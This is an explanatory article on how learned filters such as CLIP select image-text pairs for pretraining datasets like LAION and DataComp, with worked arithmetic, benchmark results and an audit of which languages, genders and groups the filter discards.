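# Learned filters for pretraining data: what they drop, what they let through, and what trained models inherit

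## How web data becomes a training set

A pretraining corpus is the large collection of text, or of images paired with text, on which developers first train a model. Most of it comes from the public web, and it contains billions of items, too many for people to review. Developers therefore use another trained model to score each item, and they remove the items that score too low. This scoring model is called a learned filter, as opposed to a word list or a fixed rule such as a minimum image size.

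Web data is filtered partly for protection, since the raw web is full of spam and pornography and contains some material that is illegal to possess. Filtering can also make models better. *DataComp* (Gadre, Ilharco and colleagues, 2023) trained one model on all 12.8 billion image-text pairs in its pool and another, with the same amount of computation, on the 1.4 billion pairs that its best filter kept. On ImageNet, a standard test of object recognition, the model trained on the full pool was right 72.3% of the time, and the model trained on the filtered data was right 79.2% of the time.

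### From a web page to a training example

A bicycle shop owner might put a photograph of a touring bike on the shop's website and describe it in the page's code as "red steel touring bike with rear rack". This short description, called alt-text, appears when the picture fails to load, and screen readers speak it aloud for blind visitors.

Some time later Common Crawl, a non-profit that has archived web pages since 2008, copies the page. It publishes a snapshot of the web about once a month. According to Common Crawl's *August 2026 Crawl Archive Now Available* (2026), that month's snapshot holds 2.14 billion pages and includes 0.7 billion addresses that the crawler had never visited.

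LAION, a German non-profit, built the best-known open image-text datasets from these snapshots. *LAION-5B* (Schuhmann, Beaumont and colleagues, 2022) describes the process. LAION's software searched Common Crawl's metadata files for image tags and kept those with an alt-text. At this point the bicycle becomes an image-text pair, consisting of a picture's address and a line of text. A language detector marked each text as English, another language, or neither. Texts in the last group were often just names of products or places. About 300 small rented machines then downloaded the pictures, each processing 10,000 links in 10 to 15 minutes.

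The team then cleaned the data using fixed rules that did not depend on what the images showed. They dropped pairs with fewer than five characters of text or less than five kilobytes of image data, along with files that looked malicious, oversized or redundant.

In the scoring step, a model called CLIP turned each picture and its alt-text into two lists of numbers and measured how well they agreed. Pairs that scored below a fixed threshold were removed. A photo of a bicycle should pass if its alt-text describes the bicycle, but the same photo might well fail if the text were "SALE best price free delivery". Alt-text like that is common because website owners often write it as a string of keywords for search engines. The CLIP step removed around 90% of some 50 billion pairs and left just under 6 billion, so a learned filter made most of the selection. *Who's in and who's out?* (2024), an audit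 of this kind of filtering, calls the data before this step the raw dataset and the data after it the filtered dataset.

In the last step, a developer downloads the images that passed the filter and trains a new model on them and their captions. When the training budget is fixed, a smaller dataset gets repeated more often. A model that processes 12.8 billion examples in total goes through a dataset of 1.4 billion about nine times and never processes the examples the filter dropped.

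### How CLIP learns

CLIP, which OpenAI released in January 2021, consists of two neural networks. The image encoder turns a picture into a vector, a list of numbers that can be treated as a position in a space with hundreds of dimensions. The text encoder turns a piece of writing into a vector in the same space, so a program can compare a photograph with a sentence by measuring the angle between their vectors. These positions acquire meaning only through training, after which a photograph of a red bicycle lies close to the words "a red bicycle" and far from "a bowl of soup".

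In *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021) trained CLIP on 400 million image-text pairs from the internet. They looked for pairs whose text contained one of 500,000 search terms, drawn largely from English Wikipedia, and took at most 20,000 pairs per term so that common subjects would not dominate. A batch of N pairs allows N × N combinations of image and text, of which only N are real. Each training step adjusts the image and text encoders to bring the N real pairs closer together and move the N² − N false ones apart. With the team's batches of 32,768 pairs, there are over a billion false ones. The team found this matching task about four times as efficient as having a model predict the words of the caption. Nobody labels the data. The only evidence that a text belongs to an image is that somebody on the web put the two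 together, so what CLIP learns to treat as a good match depends on how people caption images online.

### The LAION and DataComp datasets

OpenAI published its CLIP models but not the 400 million pairs it trained them on. To build an open equivalent, LAION used the published model as a filter. It announced LAION-400M in August 2021, and the paper *LAION-400M* (2021) followed in November. *Multimodal Deep Learning* (2023) dates the release of its successor, LAION-5B, to the end of March 2022. LAION-5B has 5.85 billion pairs: 2.32 billion with English text (known as LAION-2B-en or LAION-2B), 2.26 billion in more than a hundred other languages, and 1.27 billion whose language the detector could not determine. For comparison, MS-COCO, an older dataset with handwritten captions, has about 330,000.

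LAION distributes a table of links to images. Each row gives an image's address, alt-text, height, width and CLIP score, plus two numbers between 0 and 1 that estimate whether the image is sexually explicit and whether it has a watermark. Users have to download the images from the websites that host them. People who do this in different years will get somewhat different collections, because pages disappear. Removing a row from LAION's table does not delete the copies that others have already downloaded.

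Researchers trained several kinds of model on these tables, including open versions of CLIP. Schuhmann and colleagues report that the largest version trained on LAION-400M reached 72.8% on ImageNet, against 75.6% for OpenAI's original. Stable Diffusion, an image generator that anyone can download, was trained on LAION-2B-en and on two selections from LAION-5B, one of high-resolution pictures and one of pictures that another model had rated attractive. Google's Imagen was trained partly on LAION-400M, as were systems that describe images or answer questions about them. LAION's own paper recommended the dataset for academic research only and warned against using it in deployed products without carefully studying the resulting biases.

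DataComp, a machine-learning contest from 2023, fixed the training code and the computing budget and had entrants compete on which data to keep, whereas most such contests fix the data and have entrants compete on models. The raw material is CommonPool, also a table of links, and Gadre and colleagues report how much was lost at each stage. Common Crawl's snapshots from 2014 to 2022 yielded about 88 billion candidate pairs. The team tried to download some 40 billion and got 16.8 billion. Filters for explicit pictures and for obscene or threatening text removed 19%, leaving 13.6 billion. The team then removed near-copies of pictures in the test sets, which left 13.1 billion, randomly drew the final 12.8 billion from those, and blurred the faces it could detect.

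The organisers applied no CLIP threshold to CommonPool because entrants were meant to choose their own. This makes it unusually useful to auditors, who can run a CLIP filter on it and compare the data before and after. The organisers' own best selection is DataComp-1B, the 1.4 billion pairs used to get the 79.2% result above. It keeps a pair only if its CLIP score is in the top 30% and its image resembles those in ImageNet.

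Re-LAION-5B is a corrected version of LAION-5B, which LAION took offline in December 2023 after an outside investigator found links to suspected child sexual abuse material in it. LAION (2024) announced the new version on 30 August 2024. It has 5.5 billion pairs and no links that weren't in LAION-5B. The stricter of its two versions also leaves out most legal pornography.

### What developers use in 2026

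LAION-400M and the original LAION-5B are no longer current, but their links are still in use. *TuringViT* (2026), a paper on image encoders, starts from DataComp-1B and LAION-2B. *MONET* (Aubin, Quintana et al., 2026) built a dataset for image generators from 2.9 billion raw pairs, most of them from LAION-2B-en, and kept 103.8 million. It kept 46.3 million of LAION's 2.1 billion English pairs, about one in 45, and each of these also had to appear in the stricter version of Re-LAION. Other papers go back to the crawl. *WAON* (2025) ran six Common Crawl snapshots through much the same pipeline, replacing CLIP with a newer model, SigLIP2, and got 155 million Japanese pairs.

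The larger change is that many developers no longer rely on the captions website owners wrote. *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025), which covers a family of models that read both images and text, describes a model that rewrites each caption into a fuller one, using the original text as a hint. In *MONET*, four models wrote new captions, which took about 79% of the project's computing time. LAION's pipeline discarded pictures whose alt-text described them badly, whereas *MindVL* (2025) kept such pictures and gave them new captions. Pictures that fail on other grounds are still discarded.

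Much less is public about the leading commercial models. Google's *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card* lists deduplication, quality filtering and safety filtering, including for pornography, violence and child abuse material. Google's *Gemini Omni Flash Model Card*, which covers a video generator, says the data was filtered for compliance, safety and quality. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5*, the system card for a June 2026 model, mentions "deduplication and classification". None of these descriptions gives the thresholds or the share of material removed, so outsiders cannot use them to check a filter. Most of what anyone can verify about learned filters therefore comes from the open datasets, some of which are old.

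### Three jobs, and how to count mistakes

The word "filter" covers tools with different purposes. *MindVL*, for example, filters by CLIP scores, by scores for attractiveness, watermarks, pornography and violence, and by rules about web addresses. Such filters are meant to judge whether the caption fits the image, whether the item is good material to learn from, and whether it is safe and legal to have.

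An item can do well on any one of these and badly on the others. A tiny, blurred photograph of the bicycle with the shop's watermark across it still matches its caption. So does a pornographic picture whose alt-text says plainly what it shows, and a filter that measures only the match would keep both. LAION therefore ran a separate classifier for explicit images, but used it only to label them and left removal to whoever downloaded the dataset. The classifier marked 3% of LAION-5B's images. The DataComp team removed 19% of its own crawl, but that count includes offensive text, comes from a different classifier, and dates from before any CLIP filtering, so the gap need not mean that one crawl contained more explicit material than the other.

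Text corpora are assessed only for quality and safety, since there are no images for the words to match. *20/20 Vision Language Models* (2026) lists DCLM, FineWeb, RedPajama, Dolma and Nemotron-CC as the curated open text collections. The main tool for filtering text is often a quality classifier, a model trained to distinguish a chosen set of good writing from ordinary web text.

A filter misses some unwanted items and flags some harmless ones. In an invented example, 20 of 1,000 images are explicit, so the base rate, the share of unwanted items, is 2%. A filter flags 18 of the explicit images and 49 of the 980 harmless ones. Its recall, the share of unwanted items that it catches, is 18 out of 20, or 90%. Its precision, the share of flagged items that are unwanted, is 18 out of 67, or 27%, so nearly three quarters of the images it removes are harmless. Its pass rate, the share of a given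 kind of item that it keeps, is 95% for harmless images and 10% for explicit ones.

Precision depends heavily on the base rate. If 200 images in a batch of 1,000 are explicit, the same filter, at the same error rates, flags 180 of those and 40 of the 800 harmless ones, which raises its precision to 82%. The rarer the unwanted material, the more harmless items the filter removes for each unwanted one it catches. Overall accuracy is a poor guide here, because a filter that flagged nothing would still classify about 98% of the first batch correctly. Even with high recall, a filter can leave many unwanted items in a large dataset. Missing two images in a thousand would leave almost 12 million explicit pictures in a dataset as large as LAION-5B.

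A stricter threshold raises recall but lowers precision, and so does adding more filters. Aubin and colleagues openly accepted some wrongful removals in order to miss fewer explicit images. They ran three classifiers for explicit content and removed every image that at least one of them flagged, 1.19 million in total. Then they took a small set of known explicit images, looked by hand at the 100 nearest neighbours in the remaining data, and found nothing harmful. This check is sensible, but it covers only images that resemble the known ones.

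## How a model scores image-text pairs

CLIP's image encoder computes a vector u from the picture, and its text encoder computes a vector v from the alt-text. The CLIP score is the cosine of the angle between u and v.

CLIP score = (u · v) / (‖u‖ × ‖v‖)

The dot product u · v is the sum of the entry-by-entry products of the two vectors. Dividing it by both vectors' lengths, ‖u‖ and ‖v‖, gives a score that depends only on their directions. The score can range from −1 to 1, but scores for web data fall in a much narrower range, and a pair that matches well may score only a little over 0.3.

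Suppose the photograph from the bicycle shop has the vector (0.6, 0.8, 0), and the owner is choosing between three alt-texts. Real vectors have hundreds of entries, but the arithmetic is the same. These invented vectors all have length 1, up to rounding, so dividing by their lengths changes nothing.

| Alt-text | Text vector | Score | Threshold 0.28 | Threshold 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "red steel touring bike with rear rack" | (0.30, 0.20, 0.93) | 0.18 + 0.16 = 0.34 | kept | kept |
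| "Marlow T4 tourer" | (0.35, 0.10, 0.93) | 0.21 + 0.08 = 0.29 | kept | dropped |
| "SALE best price free delivery" | (0.10, 0.10, 0.99) | 0.06 + 0.08 = 0.14 | dropped | dropped |

The bicycle in the picture is a Marlow T4, so the second alt-text is accurate. With that alt-text, the photograph would pass the 0.28 threshold for the English part of LAION-5B but not the 0.3 threshold for LAION-400M.

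A filter of this kind scores each pair separately, so a developer can easily split billions of pairs among many machines. The score does not depend on what else is in the dataset, so a picture of a bicycle gets the same score whether it is the first bicycle in the dataset or the ten-millionth.

### Where the thresholds come from

LAION used ViT-B/32, a small version of OpenAI's CLIP, because the larger versions were not yet available when work on LAION-5B began. For languages other than English, Schuhmann and colleagues used a multilingual CLIP and a lower threshold of 0.26. The DataComp team kept the 30% of CommonPool with the highest scores instead of choosing a fixed threshold. According to *Who's in and who's out?*, that share corresponds to a threshold of 0.281 with ViT-B/32 and 0.243 with ViT-L/14, a larger CLIP. Both thresholds keep the same number of pairs, and they differ because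 the two models produce scores on different scales.

The same threshold can also remove very different shares of different pools. A cut at about 0.28 removes 70% of CommonPool, while LAION's CLIP step, with cuts at 0.28 and 0.26, removed around 90% of its raw pairs. When Gadre and colleagues applied LAION's English rule to CommonPool, about 10% of the pairs survived (1.3 billion of 12.8 billion). The score alone would have kept about 30%, so the English requirement must have removed roughly two thirds of the pairs that passed on score.

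*Who's in and who's out?* describes all these thresholds as chosen to optimise benchmark results such as ImageNet accuracy. That is clearly true of DataComp, whose team tried a range of thresholds with two CLIP models, trained a new model on each selection and compared the results. But the *LAION-400M* paper says that people settled on 0.3 by looking at pairs, and it doesn't describe this inspection further. LAION did later use benchmarks to show that its datasets were good enough to train on.

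OpenAI's model card for CLIP lists every deployed use, commercial or not, as out of scope. *Who's in and who's out?* argues that this includes using CLIP to build a deployed model's training set.

### What the score estimates

CLIP's training task determines what its score means. Given an image i and a batch of N captions, the model must pick the one caption that belongs to the image. The true caption comes from the captions people write for such an image, where a caption t has probability p(t|i). The others come from captions in general, where t has probability p(t). If caption j is the true one, the probability of the batch is p(tⱼ|i) multiplied by p(t) for each of the other captions. Dividing by the product of p(t) over all N captions, which is the same whichever caption is true, leaves p(tⱼ|i) / p(tⱼ). An ideal model would therefore assign each caption a probability proportional to this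 ratio, which is how much more likely the caption is with this image than in general.

CLIP weights each caption by exp(a × s), where s is the CLIP score and a is a constant that the model learns, close to 100 in practice. Training moves these weights towards the ideal ones. Uchiyama, Yanagi and colleagues (2025), in *CLIP-like Model as a Foundational Density Ratio Estimator*, write the result as

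p(t|i) / p(t) = exp(a × s) / Z(i)

where Z(i) is the average of exp(a × s) over captions in general. The left-hand side is a density ratio, and its logarithm is called pointwise mutual information.

When a is 100, each increase of 0.01 in the score multiplies the ratio by e, about 2.7. If the scores in the bicycle example were real, the descriptive alt-text would have a ratio about 150 times that of the model name (a gap of 0.05) and nearly 500 million times that of the sales slogan (a gap of 0.20).

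A high score means that a caption is specific to its image. The alt-text "photo" is true of every photograph, but it is about as likely to appear with one photograph as with another, so its ratio in the formula is near 1 and its score is low. The score does not measure whether a caption is well written or useful, or whether a model should learn from it.

Another weakness of a fixed threshold is that it ignores Z(i). Suppose two images both score 0.28 with their captions, but the logarithm of Z is 20 for one and 23 for the other. The ratio is then e⁸, about 3,000, for the first pair and e⁵, about 150, for the second, but the filter keeps or drops both. This could not happen in a perfectly trained CLIP. CLIP also learns to find the right image for a caption, and by Bayes' rule the ratio is the same in both directions, which requires Z to be the same for every image. Real models only approximate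 this, so Z can vary, and how much it varies has to be measured.

### Rare content

The probabilities in the formula describe the filter's own training data. OpenAI trained CLIP on 400 million pairs that it collected with its search terms, so the ratio measures how well a caption fits an image by the standards of that collection.

Rare content need not score low. Suppose a local festival's name appears in one caption in 10 million overall, but in one in 1,000 beside pictures of people in its costumes. The ratio of the second frequency to the first is 10,000. If "dog" appears in one caption in 100 overall and in half of the captions beside pictures of dogs, its ratio is only 50. A filter that scored pairs by the true ratios would score the festival higher.

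CLIP has to estimate the ratios from examples, and it may have thousands of captioned pictures of dogs but only three of the festival, or none. Where there are no examples, training doesn't directly constrain the score, which then depends on how the two networks generalise from other data. This follows from the mathematics, which doesn't determine whether the resulting errors make scores too high or too low.

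Gaps in CLIP's training data plausibly make scores too low more often than too high. If CLIP has not learned to connect a costume with the festival's name, the true pair will score much like a random one, and most random pairs fall below the threshold. There is some evidence of this for recent events. *Data Selection Through Iterative Self-Filtering for Vision-Language Settings* (Nicolicioiu, Ghotra and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier work in which OpenAI's CLIP did poorly at retrieving images of Covid-19 and the word game Wordle. Wordle became popular only after CLIP's release, so the gap in the training data is certain in that case.

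Nobody outside OpenAI can check whether older subjects were scarce in CLIP's training data, because OpenAI still has not released it. According to the textbook *Principles and Practice of Deep Representation Learning* (2026), most attempts to reproduce CLIP rely on open datasets, most commonly LAION's. Those datasets were themselves filtered with OpenAI's CLIP, so they are a poor guide to what its training data lacked. Auditors can measure which people and places the filter discards, but they would need to count what was in the training data before blaming scarcity there. Some subjects may instead have worse alt-text to begin with, and Schuhmann and colleagues warn that a CLIP model as small as theirs may accidentally remove good pairs and leave in unrelated ones.

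### What filtering gains

The strongest evidence for CLIP filtering comes from DataComp, a contest in which only the choice of data varies. At each of the contest's four scales, the organisers test the trained models on 38 tasks, such as recognising objects, classifying satellite images and finding the picture that fits a sentence. The table shows the organisers' own results with a pool of 1.28 billion pairs.

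| Filter | Pairs kept | ImageNet accuracy | Average over 38 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.28 billion | 45.9% | 43.7% |
| Basic rules (English, caption length, image size) | 298 million | 51.6% | 45.8% |
| Caption contains the name of an ImageNet class | 317 million | 56.1% | 46.6% |
| Image resembles ImageNet pictures | 293 million | 57.2% | 47.6% |
| LAION's English rule | 130 million | 55.3% | 50.1% |
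| Top 30% by CLIP score (ViT-L/14) | 384 million | 57.8% | 52.9% |
| Top 30% by CLIP score, and image resembles ImageNet pictures | 140 million | 63.1% | 53.7% |

When Gadre and colleagues took random subsets of the pool, larger subsets always did better, but when they selected pairs by CLIP score, the best subset was around 30% of the pool. The gains therefore don't come from having less data, and the score must carry information about which pairs are worth training on.

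How much filtering helps depends on the scale. With the pool of 1.28 billion pairs, keeping the top 30% by CLIP score adds 11.9 points on ImageNet. With the full 12.8 billion pairs and a larger model, it adds 4.1 points, raising accuracy from 72.3% to 76.4%. At the smallest scale, 12.8 million pairs, the combined filter did worse than the CLIP score alone. It left only 1.4 million pairs, so the model trained on each one about nine times.

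Some of the improvement is also specific to ImageNet. Requiring images to resemble ImageNet pictures, on top of a high CLIP score, adds 5.3 points on ImageNet in the table but only 0.8 on average. This is unsurprising, since the filter selects images like those in the test. Across all the team's experiments, ImageNet accuracy correlates almost perfectly with the 38-task average, but on some individual tasks the correlation is negative. A developer who picks a filter by its ImageNet result could make the model worse at one of those tasks without noticing.

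Better filtering can greatly reduce the computation needed to train a model. A single training run at DataComp's largest scale took 81 hours on 512 graphics processors. The model trained on DataComp-1B scored 79.2% on ImageNet, slightly above the 78.5% of a larger model trained on LAION-2B, and used about a ninth of the computation.

These results also apply to LAION's data. Gadre and colleagues used the same rule to select 130 million pairs each from LAION-2B and CommonPool, and the models trained on them reached 55.7% and 55.3% on ImageNet, respectively.

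### Why a better classifier can be a worse filter

Fang, Jose and colleagues (2024) found in *Data Filtering Networks* that CLIP models that recognise images more accurately are not necessarily better filters. They used a range of CLIP models, trained on different data, to filter the same pool of 128 million pairs, then trained a new model from scratch on each selection. The new models' ImageNet accuracy was uncorrelated with that of the filters. One filter with 30% lower ImageNet accuracy than OpenAI's CLIP selected equally good data.

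How well a filter worked depended on how clean its own training data was. The team trained a series of filters on 10 million pairs each. The first used only pairs from Conceptual 12M, a relatively clean collection of web captions, and the later ones had a growing share replaced with unfiltered Common Crawl data. The filters got gradually worse at recognising images as that share grew, but even a small share immediately made them worse at filtering, and the data they selected was soon only slightly better than unfiltered data.

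The density ratio suggests why a CLIP model might classify images well but filter data poorly. Online shops often put phrases like "free delivery" beside product photographs. In raw web data, that phrase is more likely to appear beside a bicycle for sale than beside a random picture, so a CLIP trained on that data should learn to give the pair a fairly high score, even if it is good at telling bicycles from scooters. This explanation is only an inference from the formula. Fang and colleagues write that nobody yet knows how to optimise directly for the quality of a dataset, and they describe the match between image and text as a weak proxy for it.

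Filtering with a CLIP model worked better than the other proxies tested. A model trained on the unfiltered pool of 128 million image-text pairs reached 17.6% accuracy on ImageNet. Accuracy rose to 26.6% with a filter that separated ImageNet pictures from ordinary web pictures, and to 28.9% with a CLIP trained on Conceptual 12M. In DataComp's experiments at the same scale, filtering with OpenAI's CLIP, which had been trained much more extensively, gave 27.3%.

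Fang and colleagues built their best filter by starting from OpenAI's weights and training on 357 million pairs whose captions people had verified. They then trained it further on ImageNet and two sets of captioned photographs. They kept the top 15% of CommonPool and called the result DFN-2B. A model trained on it reached 81.4% on ImageNet, 2.2 points more than with DataComp-1B, but its 38-task average improved by only 0.6 points. As with DataComp's combined filter, the ImageNet gain overstates the general benefit. Much of the gap between the two gains comes from the filter's extra training. Without it, a model trained on the filter's selection scored 78.7% on ImageNet and averaged 66.6%, compared with 81.4% and 66.9% with it.

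Even so, the model trained on DFN-2B did better on ImageNet than a far larger one trained on LAION-2B, with about a sixteenth of the computation. Training the filter took less than a fiftieth of the computation used to train the final model. The verified pairs were more useful for training the filter than as extra data for the final model. Adding them to DFN-2B left ImageNet accuracy practically unchanged, at 81.3%.

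### Filters trained on their own selections

Comparisons between filtered and unfiltered data don't count the roughly 13 billion examples that OpenAI's CLIP processed during its own training. Nicolicioiu and colleagues point out that this makes it hard to tell how much of the gain comes from choosing good pairs and how much from passing on what the filter had already learned. Fang and colleagues partly address this concern by noting that models trained on their filtered data outperform the filter itself, which simple copying wouldn't explain.

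Nicolicioiu and colleagues tried to avoid using an outside filter. Their model starts from random weights and trains for a while on the whole pool. It then scores every pair by the cosine between its own image and text vectors, and the top 30% or 40% are treated as probably clean. The next round of training draws more heavily on those pairs, then the updated model scores the pool again and the cycle repeats.

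A model that selects its own training data can reinforce its own mistakes. Models learn easy examples first, so early in training, difficult but correct pairs get low scores that don't distinguish them from mismatched ones. If the model then trained only on its top-scoring pairs, it would never process the difficult ones again and could not learn to score them properly. Nicolicioiu and colleagues warn that such a model may converge on a biased set of easy examples and generalise badly.

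To fix this, they keep the full pool and add a second copy of the selected pairs, so those pairs come up twice as often as the rest. A pair that scores low in the second round can still contribute to training and may score high in the sixth. The table gives their results on 11.5 million pairs. Each run processed about 102 million examples, and each figure is an average over three runs.

| Training data | ImageNet accuracy | Average over 38 tasks |
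|---|---|---|
| Whole pool | 9.0% | 19.0% |
| Only the top 30% by OpenAI's CLIP | 7.3% | 17.3% |
| Whole pool plus the top 30% by OpenAI's CLIP | 9.8% | 19.6% |
| Self-filtering, top 30% | 9.6% | 19.2% |
| Final self-filtered mix, new model | 9.9% | 19.7% |

Most of these differences in the 38-task average are no larger than the variation between runs, about one point. The ImageNet results are much more stable, and both kinds of mixing beat the whole pool on them. Training only on the pairs that OpenAI's CLIP selected did worse than not filtering.

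The length of training explains why that last result seems to contradict DataComp. In a run of 12.8 million examples, the same kind of selection raised the 38-task average from 13.5% to 15.8%. In the longer runs, the model trained on the selected pairs about 30 times each and ran out of new things to learn from them. A strict filter therefore suits a short training run better than a long one.

The experiments offer less support for the feared loop. In a separate test, the team trained four models in a row from scratch. Each model after the first trained only on the 30% of pairs that the previous model had scored highest. The average rose every time, from 13.5% to 14.6%, 15.4% and 15.6%, though four rounds may be too few for a collapse to appear. Training the models in sequence also used computing power inefficiently, since a single model that trained on the whole pool for as long as the four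 combined reached 18.4%. On a larger pool of 128 million pairs, a model that trained on a mix did better than one that trained only on its own selections. These experiments are still small compared with LAION or DataComp-1B, and the comparisons leave out the time spent scoring.

In these experiments a better model selected better data, apparently the opposite of what Fang and colleagues found. But Nicolicioiu and colleagues compared successive versions of one model with a shared pool of data, whereas the models in *Data Filtering Networks* had learned from different datasets. Accuracy is a reasonable guide to how well a model filters data only when the models being compared have the same training data.

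Developers can also weight pairs instead of dropping them. Uchiyama and colleagues weighted each training pair by how well its image matched a prompt such as "A photo of pets". This adapts a model to a chosen subject without removing any pair completely. Later in training, their model was 2 to 8 percentage points more accurate at recognising cat and dog breeds than one trained without weights.

### Quality scores from a prompted model

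A newer approach is to ask a large model in plain words to score quality. In *FineVision*, Wiedmann, Zohar and colleagues (2025) tried this on 24 million samples they had assembled from more than 200 public datasets to teach models to answer questions about images. They used two models of about 32 billion parameters each to rate every question and answer from 1 to 5 on formatting, the relevance of the answer, how much the question depended on seeing the image, and how well the image suited the question. They then trained small models of 460 million parameters on the data that scored above various thresholds and tested them on 11 benchmarks.

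Dropping the low-rated data generally didn't help. When the team required a minimum rating on all four scales at once, the model trained on the full dataset still did best.

There may have been little left to remove. FineVision's sources were already curated, unlike raw web pairs, and 97.2% of the question-answer pairs scored 4 or 5 for formatting. Also, when one of the two image-related ratings is high, the other tends to be low. Chart questions, for example, score high for how well they suit their images but lower for how much they depend on them, while captioning tasks show the reverse. Requiring high scores on both would remove many examples from whole types of task, regardless of their quality. Wiedmann and colleagues limit their conclusion to their own four scores and cite other teams that improved their models by selecting data with different methods, such as checking how consistently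 a model handles each example.

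## Which people and places the CLIP filter discards

DataComp's CLIP filter keeps 30% of CommonPool overall, but much more of some kinds of content than of others. Rachel Hong, William Agnew, Tadayoshi Kohno and Jamie Morgenstern measured these differences in *Who's in and who's out?*. They took the smallest version of CommonPool, which has 12.8 million pairs, scored every pair with OpenAI's ViT-L/14, and kept the top 3.84 million. They then calculated pass rates for different languages, countries, websites and groups of people.

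ViT-L/14 is an old model from OpenAI's 2021 CLIP family. The audit describes the CLIP score that Gadre and colleagues used to build DataComp-1B. Its findings probably apply in part to LAION, whose team used a smaller CLIP model and different thresholds.

### How the auditors identified groups

CommonPool contains no information about who appears in its pictures, so the team had to guess from indirect signs.

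| Sign | What the team examined | Known weaknesses |
|---|---|---|
| Identity words in the alt-text, such as "lesbian" or "Muslim" | Captions in the small CommonPool | Most captions don't mention identity, and "black" and "white" mostly described clothes |
| Gender and age of a face, according to Amazon's Rekognition software | 11,000 images with exactly one detected face, out of 100,000 | Such software makes more errors on some groups than on others and allows only two genders |
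| Race and gender of a face, by comparison with labelled portraits | The same 11,000 images | Relies on CLIP's own vectors |
| Language of the alt-text | 100,000 captions | The content of a caption can mislead the detector |
| Country in the web address | All 12.8 million pairs | Only a rough guide to what a page is about |
| Location of the web server | 770,000 pairs | Many sites use servers abroad |

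The portrait comparison used the Chicago Face Database, which has pictures of 597 people who stated their own race and gender. The team computed CLIP vectors for these portraits and for the faces from CommonPool, then gave each CommonPool face the most common label among its nearest portraits (seven for gender, five for race). On 160 portraits held back for testing, the method got gender right every time and race right 90.6% of the time, but it got race right for only 65% of Latina women. Web photographs are messier than portraits, so the error rates on CommonPool are probably higher. Because the labels come from CLIP's vectors, the results show how the filter treats faces that CLIP groups together, and those groups may not match how the people would describe themselves.

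People disagree when they label race from images, so better software would not remove the uncertainty. For *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M* (2025), Girrbach, Alaniz and colleagues had two people label the same 648 images. Their agreement on race and ethnicity was 0.65, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The team's classifier agreed with the two people at 0.64.

### LGBTQ+ keywords

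Captions with "gay", "lesbian", "bisexual", "transgender" or "homosexual" passed the filter at much lower rates than captions with other identity words. Captions with "woman" or "women" passed 61% of the time, twice the rate for the whole pool. Some of that difference comes from language, since the identity words are mostly English and 48% of English captions passed. The rest may be because a caption with "woman" usually describes something in the picture.

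CLIP wasn't trained to detect offensive content, but it produced a pattern that earlier researchers had found in a text filter based on banned words. One possible explanation is that captions score higher when their words are specific to the picture, and sexual orientation is often not visible in a photograph. The caption "Bisexual author at a book signing" may be accurate, but CLIP has little in the picture to match with "bisexual". CLIP may also have learned to associate words for sexual orientation with particular kinds of image, such as pornography or pride parades, and so give them low scores when they appear with ordinary portraits. The pass rates alone aren't enough to distinguish between these explanations.

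Hong and colleagues also looked at combinations of identity words. Captions with Asian or Latino keywords passed more often when they also contained words for women than when they contained words for men, while the reverse was true for "European". The team included any combination that occurred at least 10 times, so some are very rare. With 10 captions, a pass rate has a standard error of up to 16 percentage points, which makes the results for the rarest combinations weak evidence.

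### Exclusion amplification

Among the 11,000 images with one face, Rekognition labelled 42.1% more faces male than female. After filtering, the difference rose to 63.9%. The team use the term exclusion amplification for this pattern, in which the filter discards groups at a higher rate if they were already rarer in the raw data.

The two pass rates follow from these figures. If M and F are the numbers of male-labelled and female-labelled images, and p_M and p_F are their pass rates, then

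(M / F after filtering) = (M / F before filtering) × (p_M / p_F)

The ratio M / F rises from 1.421 to 1.639, so p_M / p_F is 1.639 / 1.421, or about 1.153. The team also report that p_M is about 3.8 percentage points higher than p_F, so 0.153 × p_F is about 0.038. The pass rates are therefore about 24.8% for female-labelled faces and 28.6% for male-labelled ones. The table applies these rates to a hypothetical 1,000 female-labelled images.

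| | Labelled female | Labelled male | Male surplus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before filtering | 1,000 | 1,421 | 42% |
| Pass rate | 24.8% | 28.6% | |
| After filtering | 248 | 406 | 64% |

The same change looks smaller as a share of all the images, with female-labelled faces falling from 41.3% to 37.9%. With about 11,000 images, a gap of 3.8 points is more than four times its standard error, so it is unlikely to be due to chance.

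The portrait method showed a similar but weaker pattern. For gender, the team kept only the 5,514 faces whose seven nearest portraits all had the same label. The filter passed 608 of the 2,444 female-labelled faces (24.9%) and 847 of the 3,070 male-labelled ones (27.6%). Male-labelled faces outnumbered female-labelled ones by 26% before filtering and 39% after. The seven-portrait rule excluded half of the faces, which may explain why the male surplus before filtering is so much smaller than with Rekognition.

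A stricter threshold would probably amplify the imbalance more. If scores in both groups follow bell curves of the same width, pass rates of 24.8% for female-labelled faces and 28.6% for male-labelled faces imply that the male curve lies about 0.12 standard deviations higher. A threshold that passed only 10% of female-labelled faces would then pass about 12.2% of male-labelled ones. The surplus of male-labelled faces would rise from 64% to 73%, although the filter would score both groups as before.

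At young ages, female-labelled faces are more common than male-labelled ones and pass the filter more often. At older ages, such as 60 to 69, male-labelled faces are more common and pass more often. The filter therefore widens both existing gaps, which disadvantages younger men and older women.

The apparent size of the imbalance also depends on what one counts. Girrbach and colleagues labelled almost 200 million people in LAION-400M, including those in group pictures, and found 42% men and 35% women, or only 20% more men than women. LAION-400M used a stricter CLIP threshold than LAION-5B. The researchers had no unfiltered version to compare it with, so they could not measure what the filter changed.

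### Race

The results for race don't fit exclusion amplification. Images grouped as Asian had the lowest pass rate, followed by White, Latino and Black. Filtering therefore slightly increased the number of Black and Latino faces relative to White ones, which made up 66.8% of the labelled images in the raw data.

Pass rates can differ as much within a group as between groups. Among faces grouped as Black, 35% of male faces passed, compared with 29% of female faces.

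The high pass rate may result from how sports agencies write captions. Girrbach and colleagues found that basketball, football and championships were among the topics most strongly associated with Black men in LAION-400M. If many of these pictures are press photographs of athletes, their captions probably name the player and the event, and CLIP would tend to give them high scores. Nobody has tested this in CommonPool.

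Captions that mention better-paid or more prestigious occupations were slightly more likely to fail the filter, which also doesn't fit a simple pattern of the filter favoring privileged groups. Hong and colleagues consider the effect too small to interpret.

### English and other languages

The largest gap in the audit is between languages. The detector labelled 35.5% of captions as English, and 48% of these pairs passed. Since the filter keeps 30% of all pairs, about 20% of the others must have passed. Filtering therefore raised the English share of the data from about a third to 57%. Spanish, Dutch, French, Catalan, German and Portuguese had the next highest pass rates, and languages with fewer captions in the raw data generally had lower ones.

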